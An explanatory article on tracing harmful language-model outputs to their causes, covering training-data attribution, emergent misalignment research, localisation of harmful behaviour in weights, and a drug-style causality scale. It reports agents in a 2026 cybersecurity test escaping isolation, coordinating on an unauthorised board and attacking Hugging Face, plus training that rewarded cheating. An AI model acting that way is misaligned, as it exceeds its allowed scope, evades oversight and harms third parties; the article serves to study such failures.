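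Real models are far too big for the exact calculation. With 8 billion weights, $H$ would have 64 billion billion entries, and the gradient for a single example already takes 16 GB (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, estimates each layer's curvature separately from two much smaller matrices. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions. The crudest shortcut ignores curvature and checks only how closely the example's gradient lines up with the output's.

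In theory, the formula predicts the effect of retraining well when the loss is shaped like a bowl and training has reached the bottom, but language models rarely meet either condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets a score as how strongly the trained model would respond if an example were given more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

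### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers can check the estimates by training many models, leaving a different random part of the data out of each, and comparing the predicted order of the results with the actual order. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right, and 0 means it was no better than chance. Quirke and colleagues ran this check on 50 test passages, using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

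| Method | What it uses | Correlation with actual retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | The training run, simplified into a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each training example's weight would affect the model's output. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of a 2-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions get worse as more data is removed, because MAGIC assumes that the effects of tiny changes scale linearly to large ones.

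The method takes three to five times as much computation as the training run itself for every output under investigation. A developer could do this for one serious incident and a short round of fine-tuning, but hardly for pretraining. The method also requires the intermediate states of the training run and sometimes a modified training procedure. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce the computation when there are many outputs to explain, but its language model had only 92 million weights.

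The methods that need less compute can still be useful despite their low correlations. Random parts of a dataset are much alike, so it is hard to predict the order of their effects, but an investigator mainly needs a method to identify the most influential data correctly. Removing that data and retraining is therefore a more relevant test. Quirke and colleagues ran this test with MAGIC on a model with 7 billion weights, looking for the tokens that had taught it about biosecurity. Removing the 10% of tokens ranked highest raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

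For larger models, researchers often evaluate attribution methods without retraining. Heo and colleagues shrank the stored record of each example from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB on a model with 32 billion weights, and judged the result by how well its rankings matched EK-FAC's. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more with EK-FAC tended to predict the effects of retraining better. But if EK-FAC's correlation with retraining results is around 0.26, a method can match its rankings perfectly and still identify the wrong examples.

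Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a different check on cases where they already knew the cause. They picked out every sentence they could find in the training text that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model with those sentences and one with them removed. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Then they counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence were among the removed sentences.

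| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten from the removed group, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, or words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as which city is a country's capital | 26–35% |

Many of the misses were loosely relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, most of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris but not France.

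These rankings used the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the wrong one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, the ranking worked poorly without this subtraction. The pharmacy's developer should likewise look for conversations that raise the probability of the wrong approval more than that of the correct warning. Otherwise, the conversations at the top of the list may just be those that taught the model to talk about painkillers.

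All of these models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each with only one random seed. It is unclear whether the same percentages would apply to a modern chatbot.

### Searching the training text

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for the source of an output. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. The search takes seconds and requires no gradients. An exact match with a long, unusual passage is a good reason to suspect that the model memorised it.

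But a match is only evidence that a passage resembles the output, and the model might have given the same answer without it. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported well. After they removed the sentences linking the two names in each fact and retrained, the new model still got about 400 of them right. It may have inferred these from related facts, or the filter may have missed some wordings. For any of those 400, a search of the original text would have found an obvious source, but removing it did not stop the model from getting the fact right.

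Searching training data for harmful words can also miss a real cause. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 until it was misaligned, meaning that it behaved harmfully without being asked to. They had it write sequences of numbers and removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Fine-tuning on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

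Keyword search finds known causes better than one might expect. Sindlinger and colleagues compared influence functions with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. BM25 found the right sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", where the clue is a single word, and tied with the best influence method on questions. It did worse on everything else. It seems sensible to search first and then test the matches by retraining.

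### Emergent misalignment

The best-controlled link between training data and harmful outputs comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in general. In the original experiment, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of Qwen 2.5 built for coding.

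Two control datasets link the misalignment to the training data. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not become misaligned either. The second dataset is close to a matched control, because it kept the flaws and changed mainly the stated purpose. The misalignment therefore came from the combination of flawed code and a user who had not asked for it. An investigator could not have found this by scoring the code alone.

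Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and career advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues studied which training examples contributed most to it. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice and asked it 44 unrelated or loosely related questions, ten times each. Another model rated more than 95% of the answers acceptable before fine-tuning and about 45% misaligned afterwards.

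They then used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on the misaligned answers, removed a fifth of them and retrained, with 12 runs for each version.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | No significant change |
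| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

The scores are clearly informative, since the results moved in the predicted directions and removing data at random had almost no effect. Training on only the top tenth of the ranking produced far more misalignment than training on only the bottom tenth. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) validated a similar ranking by retraining on other datasets, including one made up of mistakes in school mathematics.

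But removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate by only 5 percentage points. This doesn't mean that those examples caused only a ninth of the problem, because a random 5% of the dataset, fewer than 300 examples, made the model as misaligned as the full set did. Almost any small subset can cause the behaviour, so removing one leaves many others. The dataset as a whole caused the misalignment, and it makes little sense to attribute it to particular pieces of advice.

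The rankings also depended on the model. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the calculation on the same model with different seeds, the scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. An outsider who computes influence on an open model as a stand-in for a closed one may therefore identify the wrong training examples. The influential examples had a moderate tendency to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but Paulo and colleagues could not otherwise explain their influence.

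### Following the behaviour inside the model

Researchers have also studied what this fine-tuning changes inside the network. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. Paulo and colleagues describe earlier work that found patterns of internal activity corresponding to an "evil" persona. Strengthening these patterns while the model was answering made it more misaligned, and weakening them reduced the misalignment but did not remove it completely.

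In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of weights that contributed to emergent misalignment. They set these weights to zero in a fresh copy of the model, then fine-tuned it on bad advice. The copy still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. Zeroing weights identified using one subject, such as risky finance, often had the same effect when the bad advice was about another, such as extreme sports. Zeroing random weights had no such effect.

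Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also leave traces that an investigator can read without seeing the data. The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) has four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. Record the activity in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample.
3. Subtract the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences.
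4. Translate the average difference into tokens, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activity while it writes and see what comes out.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference while the model answered a request for a joke, it began to recommend tripling the risk. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences alone, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", a trace that searching the training text could not have revealed. Across 33 test models, an AI agent with these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

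This is useful when a company won't disclose how it fine-tuned a model, if the investigator has the weights from before and after fine-tuning. But a trace of financial advice doesn't show that the advice caused any particular answer. A missing trace doesn't rule out such training either, since mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly erased the trace. Commercial fine-tuning usually covers many subjects, and the researchers warn that these narrow test models may not represent it well.

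### Which parts of the network carry harmful outputs

Two studies from April 2026 tried to locate harmful generation inside the network. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular component. They took pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, one harmful and one harmless, and ran both. Then they ran the harmful prompt again, but replaced one component's activity with its activity from the harmless run. If $P_{hf}$ and $P_{hl}$ are the next-token probabilities for the harmful and harmless prompts, and $P^*_{hf}(M)$ are those after replacing component *M*, the component's indirect effect is

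$$IE(M) = |P_{hf} - P_{hl}| - |P^*_{hf}(M) - P_{hl}|$$

A positive value means that the replacement moved the model's next token towards what it would have been for the harmless prompt. In six models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the largest positive values came from late layers, specifically from the blocks that transform information at each position rather than from attention, which moves information between positions.

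The result is weaker evidence about harmful content than the paper's title suggests. A model with safety training will often refuse the harmful prompt and answer the harmless one. Shifting the harmful run towards the harmless one may then remove a refusal and make the output more harmful. The two prompts also differ in topic, so some of the effect may be unrelated to harm. The whole-layer scores are also puzzling. If the researchers had replaced everything passing through a layer, the rest of the computation would have matched the harmless run exactly, and every layer would have received the maximum score. Values near zero suggest that they replaced less, which makes it hard to compare layers.

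Orgad and colleagues instead removed weights and measured complete answers. They collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had bypassed and estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers. They excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks, then set the remaining highest-scoring weights to zero. These made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

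Harmful answers became much rarer, even when the researchers prevented the model from refusing. Most other abilities survived, though the models followed instructions less well and refused some innocent requests about money. Removing weights identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for violence, while removing a random set of similar weights did not. This is good evidence that harmful answers on different subjects depend on some of the same weights. Orgad and colleagues claim only "necessity but not sufficiency", because a model that kept only those weights could not write at all. That necessity is limited, since fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the behaviour.

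### Why a location is not an origin

Finding the weights that produce a behaviour doesn't show which stage of training caused it, because every stage adjusts the same weights. Suppose a weight that matters for the wrong approval was 0.80 after pretraining and 0.83 after fine-tuning. Setting it to zero removes what both stages contributed to it, so if the wrong approvals stop, either stage could have been responsible.

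A better test would be to reset the suspect weights to their values at an earlier checkpoint. If returning them to 0.80 stops the wrong approvals, then the approvals depended on how fine-tuning changed those weights. Stage-level estimates like those of Zhang and colleagues address the same question without singling out weights.

Orgad and colleagues' results show how easily an investigator could blame the wrong stage of training. They repeated the pruning on successive checkpoints of OLMo 3. In the early checkpoints, pruning that left other abilities intact reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more. From preference training onwards, such pruning also reduced harmful answers in models that were unable to refuse. The explanation is probably that pretraining supplied the ability to write harmful text, and safety training separated some of the weights behind it from those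 the model uses for everything else. But an investigator might conclude that preference training had created a mechanism for harm. Orgad and colleagues favour an explanation of the first kind, but note that only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of safety training from that of further training in general.

### A developer's own trace: the goblins

OpenAI's investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins is a rare public example of a developer tracing an odd behaviour to a training signal. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. When the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers containing those words with answers to the same training task that did not. The comparison pointed to the reward for the Nerdy personality.

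Comparing answers to the same task is a good design because it rules out the possibility that some tasks call for goblins. But answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. A simple check would be to replace "goblin" with an ordinary noun in an answer and score it again. OpenAI describes no such test. The result wouldn't matter much for the repair, since a reward for playfulness could spread goblins just as well, but it would help show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the playfulness around it.

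The search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, a form of text matching, found several overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Finding these words in the examples makes it plausible that GPT-5.5 learned the habit there, but a model that already had the habit could have written the examples, and training on them might not have strengthened it much.

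OpenAI could settle the matter by training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and comparing how often each version mentions goblins. It doesn't report having done this. Retiring the Nerdy personality doesn't test the same thing, because that removed a system prompt without changing the trained weights. A later model with fewer goblins wouldn't separate the causes either, since OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the examples.

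## Outputs with several causes at once

Most of the tests so far change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Suppose, though, that the pharmacy rewrites its system prompt in the same week that the developer updates the model, and wrong approvals jump. An engineer who runs all four combinations gets these harm rates:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 2% |
| New model | 3% | 40% |

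The rate has risen by 39 percentage points. Restoring the old prompt cuts it by 37 points, to 3%, and restoring the old model instead cuts it by 38 points, to 2%, so each change seems to account for nearly the whole rise. The two effects add up to 75 points, almost twice the actual increase. But when each change is made alone to the old system, the new prompt adds 1 point and the new model adds 2, which leaves 36 points unexplained.

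Those 36 points are the interaction, the part of the rise that occurs only when both changes are present. By the 1 − 1/RR formula, at least 92.5% of the wrong approvals needed the new prompt and at least 95% needed the new model. The two groups must overlap, so at least 87.5% needed both and have no single cause.

The pharmacy's new prompt worked well on the old model, and the developer's new model worked well with the old prompt, so each company can easily blame the other. OpenAI suspected a similar combination in the GPT-4o update.

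### Splitting the total

If the companies have agreed to share the cost of the damage, they may still want to divide the 39 points. The Shapley value does this by introducing the changes in both possible orders and averaging:

| Order | Points added by the prompt | Points added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt first | 1 | 38 |
| Model first | 37 | 2 |
| Average | 19 | 20 |

The Shapley value gives each change its own small effect plus half of the interaction, so the shares add up to 39. The prompt's share is 19 points, but restoring the old prompt would lower the harm rate by 37. The share also does not mean that the prompt caused 19 of every 40 wrong approvals and the model caused the others. Halving the interaction is a reasonable way to divide a total, but no experiment could show that half of the interaction belongs to the prompt.

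The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the system. Suppose the model update consisted of a new reward and new training data, that each adds 1 point by itself, and that the 36-point interaction requires both of them and the new prompt. The interaction is now split among three causes, so each gets 12 points. The prompt's share falls from 19 to 13, although the system and all four harm rates in the first table are the same as before.

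### When either cause is enough

Now suppose the new prompt and the new model each raise the harm rate to 40% alone, and the rate is still 40% with both. As with two redundant lines in a system prompt, undoing one change has no effect, so the pharmacy has to undo both to lower the rate. The Shapley shares would be 19.5 points each, barely different from the 19 and 20 points in the first example.

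Philosophers who study "actual causation" try to define what caused a particular event in cases like this. Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition, a factor can count as a cause if the investigator can change some other part of the situation so that the harm occurs with the factor but not without it. Here the investigator would restore the old model and then test the prompt. With the old model, the harm depends on the prompt, so the prompt was a cause even though removing it from the real system had no effect. By the same reasoning, the model update was also a cause. The definition limits which changes the investigator may make, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. A later version by Halpern treats the prompt and the update together as the cause, and each one as part of it.

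The definition is most useful when one possible cause was a backup that was never used. Suppose the pharmacy's system prompt includes a list of safe drug combinations that wrongly includes an unsafe one, and a leaflet in its database contains the same error. The chatbot opens the leaflet only if the list has no answer. If an engineer deletes the list, the chatbot opens the leaflet and still approves the unsafe combination, so the list appears harmless. But the log shows that the chatbot never opened the leaflet on the day of the incident. The engineer should block access to the leaflet and delete the list again. If the wrong approval disappears, it came from the list. The leaflet still needs correcting, even though it did not cause this answer.

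Hana Chockler and Halpern turned the idea into a measure of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. The prompt and the model each score ½ if either alone is enough to cause the harm, and 1 if the harm needs both. Unlike Shapley shares, these scores differ between the two cases, but they don't add up to a fixed total.

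These definitions work best for events that don't involve chance, so applying them to one chatbot answer would mean fixing the sampler's random draws. Zhang and colleagues add that researchers have mostly applied the definitions to small problems, such as two people throwing rocks at a bottle, and that the definitions are hard to apply to the training of a large model.

### How doctors assess pairs of drugs

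Doctors meet the same problem when two drugs are harmful only together. Assessors had used the Naranjo questionnaire for such interactions, but it was meant for single drugs, and some of its questions make no sense for a pair, as Horn, Hansten and Chan (2007) point out in *Proposal for a New Tool to Evaluate Drug Interaction Cases*. For example, "Did the event improve when the patient stopped the drug?" doesn't specify which drug.

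Their replacement, the Drug Interaction Probability Scale, also produces a score from ten questions, but it distinguishes the precipitant drug from the object drug, whose effect the precipitant changes. If a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin starts bleeding after adding an antibiotic that slows the breakdown of warfarin, the antibiotic is the precipitant and warfarin is the object. Medical Algorithms' *Drug Interaction Probability Scale (DIPS) of Horn et al* includes questions about whether the event fits the known properties of each drug, and whether it stopped when the patient gave up the precipitant with no change in the object drug. *Know what questions to ask to assess drug interaction* lists later questions about whether the interaction returned when the patient took the precipitant again while still taking the object drug, and whether the object drug's level in the blood fits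 the explanation.

Keeping one drug constant while withdrawing the other is good practice for prompts and models too, but it can't establish an interaction. In the first table, restoring the old prompt while keeping the new model lowers the harm rate from 40% to 3%. The drop would be the same if the new prompt were harmful on every model and produced a 38% harm rate on the old one. To distinguish these cases, the engineer has to run the new prompt on the old model. Doctors can rarely run the equivalent test, which is why the scale depends so much on what pharmacologists already know about each drug.

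### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

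OpenAI's description of the cause changed over the following weeks. Its first statement, on 21 July, called the intrusion a "security incident". Its technical report in August described "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In September, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* said that OpenAI had at first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, but now attributed it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

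The published evidence supports several causes, some much better than others.

| Factor | Evidence | Was it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A way from the test environment to the internet | The agents had to get online to reach Hugging Face | Yes |
| No production system prompt or scaffolding | With both in place, the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold | Probably, for an attack of this size |
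| Tasks that no model had solved | These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board | Probably, but OpenAI reports no run without them |
| Very long runs | Participation in the board rose with reasoning effort | Probably, for many of the agents |
| Contact between agents | Agents shared discoveries and divided the work | Probably, for an attack of this size |
| Training that rewarded workarounds | Probing of the surroundings increased during training and sometimes earned a reward | Unknown |
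| Warnings that did not stop the tests | Staff saw activity on an earlier board in late May and again in June | Stopping the tests would have prevented this attack |

The second row comes closest to a proper experiment, because OpenAI built a new test after the incident and compared configurations. But it changed the system prompt and the scaffolding together, so their effects can't be separated. It also published no harm rates and did not name the model it tested. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that led the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, so the result may come from a different model. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented every attempt, because it would leave about seven of 700 agents, although seven could not have shared the work in the same way.

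OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It reports that the filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, which is unsurprising because the agents' task was to exploit software. Leaving the filters on might have prevented the intrusion but would also have defeated the purpose of the test.

The evidence on unsolved tasks is strong but indirect. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and by the table's figures, each of these was about 47 times as likely as any other task to appear on the board. Agents with hard tasks may also have kept working longer, which would have given them more time to find the board. Rerunning ExploitGym without the unsolved tasks, with the same limits on time and reasoning, would distinguish between the two explanations.

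An earlier repair shows that some of the causes were replaceable. In the weeks before the attack, agents had already used a message board and reached the internet. In early July OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, rebuilt the affected service, which erased the board, and restarted the tests. By the end of 8 July agents had created a new board and found another way online. The intrusion required some way online, but closing one gap didn't prevent it. Similarly, restoring only the old prompt doesn't prevent a harm that the new model is enough to cause.

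Training is the hardest factor to judge. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that rewards reinforced it. OpenAI concludes only that this "may have contributed". It would have to train a comparable model without those rewards to find out. The research model's 95% share of the agents doesn't show whether training contributed either, because Wijk and colleagues do not report how many agents of each model OpenAI started.

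The two investigations also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do. This mistake may therefore have been another cause, in which case hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

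### Why people name different causes

Outside experts disagreed about the incident. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, told NPR that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards" and that the system had followed its instructions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the intrusion. A writer for the security company Bitdefender blamed OpenAI's failure to isolate the test. But thezvi argued that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough unless developers fix the training. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Fortune that the incident should make people take "loss of control seriously".

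Cools is right about the safeguards, but the instructions explain less than he suggests. They called for complex attacks, but according to Wijk and colleagues, they also made clear that each agent should use only one specified flaw in its assigned target. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside the task, and a few that found the board refused to take part.

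Much of the remaining disagreement is about the reference configuration. The intrusion needed both a model that would break out if it could and an environment that it could break out of. Khlaaf and the Bitdefender writer focus on the environment and compare the incident with a properly isolated test. Thezvi expects environments to have flaws and compares these models with better-behaved ones. All three could therefore accept the same table of harm rates and still name different causes. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, Thezvi also objects to describing production safeguards as "reducing misalignment", because the safeguards may suppress the symptoms without changing the model.

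People tend to name a cause that somebody could have changed. A security engineer can improve the isolation, an alignment researcher can work on the rewards, and ExploitGym's maintainers can remove impossible tasks. People also tend to name whatever departed from normal. Investigators usually blame a fire on the match rather than the oxygen, because oxygen is always there. In a factory that is supposed to keep oxygen out, they would blame the leak. Switching off safeguards may look normal to people who test hacking ability professionally and reckless to everyone else.

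Databases that record a single "root cause" per incident need a rule for choosing one when a report gives several. Wang and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. This keeps the labels consistent, but the chosen cause isn't necessarily the most influential or the easiest to repair.

### Cause and fault

Finding a cause does not establish who is at fault. The intrusion also depended on weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, but the victim does not seem as much to blame as the company running the agents. Fault depends on what people knew and what precautions they owed to others, and replaying the agents' sessions can't reveal either.

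The early warnings matter more here than in the causal account. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. Whether that advice was negligent depends on what the team could reasonably have inferred at the time. OpenAI says the board's significance was not apparent to the people leading its response in early July, although another internal team had seen similar activity in May.

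Calling the models misaligned also doesn't clear OpenAI, which trained them, chose the test and decided which safeguards to use. A court could accept OpenAI's explanation of the agents' behaviour in full and still find that it should have isolated them better. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* calls liability for such an attack an open question, because US and UK laws were written with human intent in mind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents.

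## A drug-style causality scale for AI outputs

The evidence on the Hugging Face intrusion ranged from a controlled comparison to plausible guesses, and the investigators had no standard grades for its strength. Drug-safety assessors have such grades, and medical researchers have proposed borrowing their methods. In 2021 Embi suggested the term *algorithmovigilance* for monitoring harm from algorithms in healthcare, by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of harm from medicines.

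Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) develop the analogy in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*. They point out that existing monitoring mostly detects changes in an AI system's performance rather than their causes. A hospital may then switch off a system that somebody could have corrected. Where a drug assessor would use dechallenge and rechallenge, they recommend reproducibility tests to find the conditions under which the error occurs, and ablation studies to find which component caused it. They also suggest retraining or redesigning the system in some cases, though this is more a repair than a test.

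The proposal doesn't provide a way to reach a verdict. It lists the six WHO-UMC categories for drugs but offers no counterpart for AI, and it doesn't explain how to weigh a successful ablation against, say, suspicious timing.

Nobody appears to have published a causality scale for language model outputs. The scale below is an illustration that nobody has validated. It adapts each of the ten questions in the Naranjo questionnaire and keeps the original points and grades.

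### Ten questions, translated

The assessor scores each candidate cause separately, against a stated reference configuration. "Do not know" always scores 0.

| | About a drug | About an AI output | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier conclusive reports | Have earlier investigations shown that this kind of candidate can produce this kind of output? | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Event after the drug | Did the output appear, or become more common, after someone introduced or changed the candidate? | +2 | −1 |
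| 3 | Improvement on stopping | Did the harm rate fall in a withdrawal test? | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | Return on restarting | Did the harm rate rise again in a re-exposure test? | +2 | −1 |
| 5 | Other possible causes | Can another candidate, added alone to the reference configuration, produce at least half the recorded harm rate? | −1 | +2 |
| 6 | Reaction to a placebo | Did a neutral edit change the harm rate as much as the withdrawal did? | −1 | +1 |
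| 7 | Toxic level in the blood | Do records show that the suspect text, setting or data was present? | +1 | 0 |
| 8 | Effect of dose | Did the harm rate rise with more of the candidate, or fall with less? | +1 | 0 |
| 9 | Similar reaction in the past | Did similar outputs occur in other sessions with the same candidate? | +1 | 0 |
| 10 | Objective evidence | Does a complete log confirm the output? | +1 | 0 |

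The drug scale's questions about withdrawal, re-exposure and dose apply well to AI outputs. The placebo question is more practical for a prompt than for a drug, because a neutral edit takes only minutes.

Other questions change their meaning. A patient may or may not have taken a drug, but every chatbot answer comes after some training, some settings and some message. Question 2 therefore has to be about a change, with the system before the change as the reference configuration. Question 5 needs a threshold because the harm rate without the suspect is seldom exactly zero, but the choice of one half is arbitrary. Question 7 is easier to satisfy than in the drug version. A blood test has to find the drug at a toxic concentration, whereas a log only has to show that a line was in the prompt, even though the line may have had no effect.

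Question 1 has a different problem. Reports about a drug stay relevant for decades because the molecule stays the same, but developers replace their models every few months. The answer will almost always be no if the assessor accepts only reports about the same version of the model. If reports about any model count, the answer will almost always be yes, because experiments have implicated each of the six candidates in at least one model.

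### One incident, six candidates

Suppose the pharmacy adds "Be brief and reassuring" to its chatbot's system prompt on a Monday. On Thursday a customer writes, "These two painkillers are fine together, right?" The chatbot retrieves a leaflet with a misleading table and wrongly approves the combination. The leaflet has been in the database for a year, and the model and its temperature setting of 1 have not changed in six months. In the month before the prompt changed, the few customers who asked about such combinations all got correct answers. Since the change, several have received wrong approvals, some of them when the chatbot had not retrieved the leaflet.

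The pharmacy has the full log and runs each version of the system 100 times.

| Version | Wrong approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 60 |
| Without the new line | 12 |
| New line restored | 61 |
| Without the opening hours (neutral edit) | 58 |
| New line included twice | 78 |
| Without the misleading leaflet | 35 |
| Misleading leaflet restored | 59 |
| Without an unrelated leaflet (neutral edit) | 62 |
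| Plain question in place of the leading one | 52 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 69 |
| Previous version of the model, with older fine-tuning | 57 |

For question 5, the pharmacy starts from a version without the new line, the misleading leaflet or the leading wording. This version gives 2 wrong approvals in 100 runs. Adding only the new line raises that to 33, only the leaflet to 9, and only the leading wording to 3. Only the new line exceeds 30, which is half the recorded rate, so it is the only candidate that counts as able to cause the wrong approvals by itself.

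In the scores below, a dash means "do not know".

| Question | System prompt | Other context (leaflet) | User's message | Decoding settings | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Timing | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3. Withdrawal | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4. Re-exposure | +2 | +2 | – | – | – | – |
| 5. Others alone | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
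| 6. Neutral edit | +1 | +1 | – | – | – | – |
| 7. Presence | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | – | – |
| 8. Dose | +1 | – | – | 0 | – | – |
| 9. Similar sessions | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Log | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **5** | **1** | **1** | **0** | **0** |
| **Grade** | **Definite** | **Probable** | **Possible** | **Possible** | **Doubtful** | **Doubtful** |

The top of the ranking is sensible, because the new line caused most of the harm and the leaflet added to it. The line also gets the maximum score, which hardly any drug given to a patient could get, and the pharmacy needed only an afternoon of replays to establish this.

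The bottom of the ranking is much less convincing. When the pharmacy lowered the temperature, wrong approvals increased. Nobody tested pretraining, but temperature still ranks above it because the log records the temperature. Fine-tuning and pretraining both score 0, although the pharmacy compared two rounds of fine-tuning and found little difference, whereas the effect of pretraining is unknown.

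The grade for training also depends on the comparison. Suppose a competitor's model wrongly approves the painkillers in only 3 of 100 runs on the same input, and the assessor uses that model as the reference configuration. The weights as a whole then score 1 point for withdrawal, 2 for re-exposure when the pharmacy switches back, and 2 because no other candidate produces the harm on the competitor's model. They also score the points for earlier reports, presence and the log, and a point is deducted for timing. The total is 7, which changes the weights from a "doubtful" cause to a "probable" one. Both grades are defensible, but each means little unless the assessor states the comparison used.

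### Grading Grok and Replit from public facts

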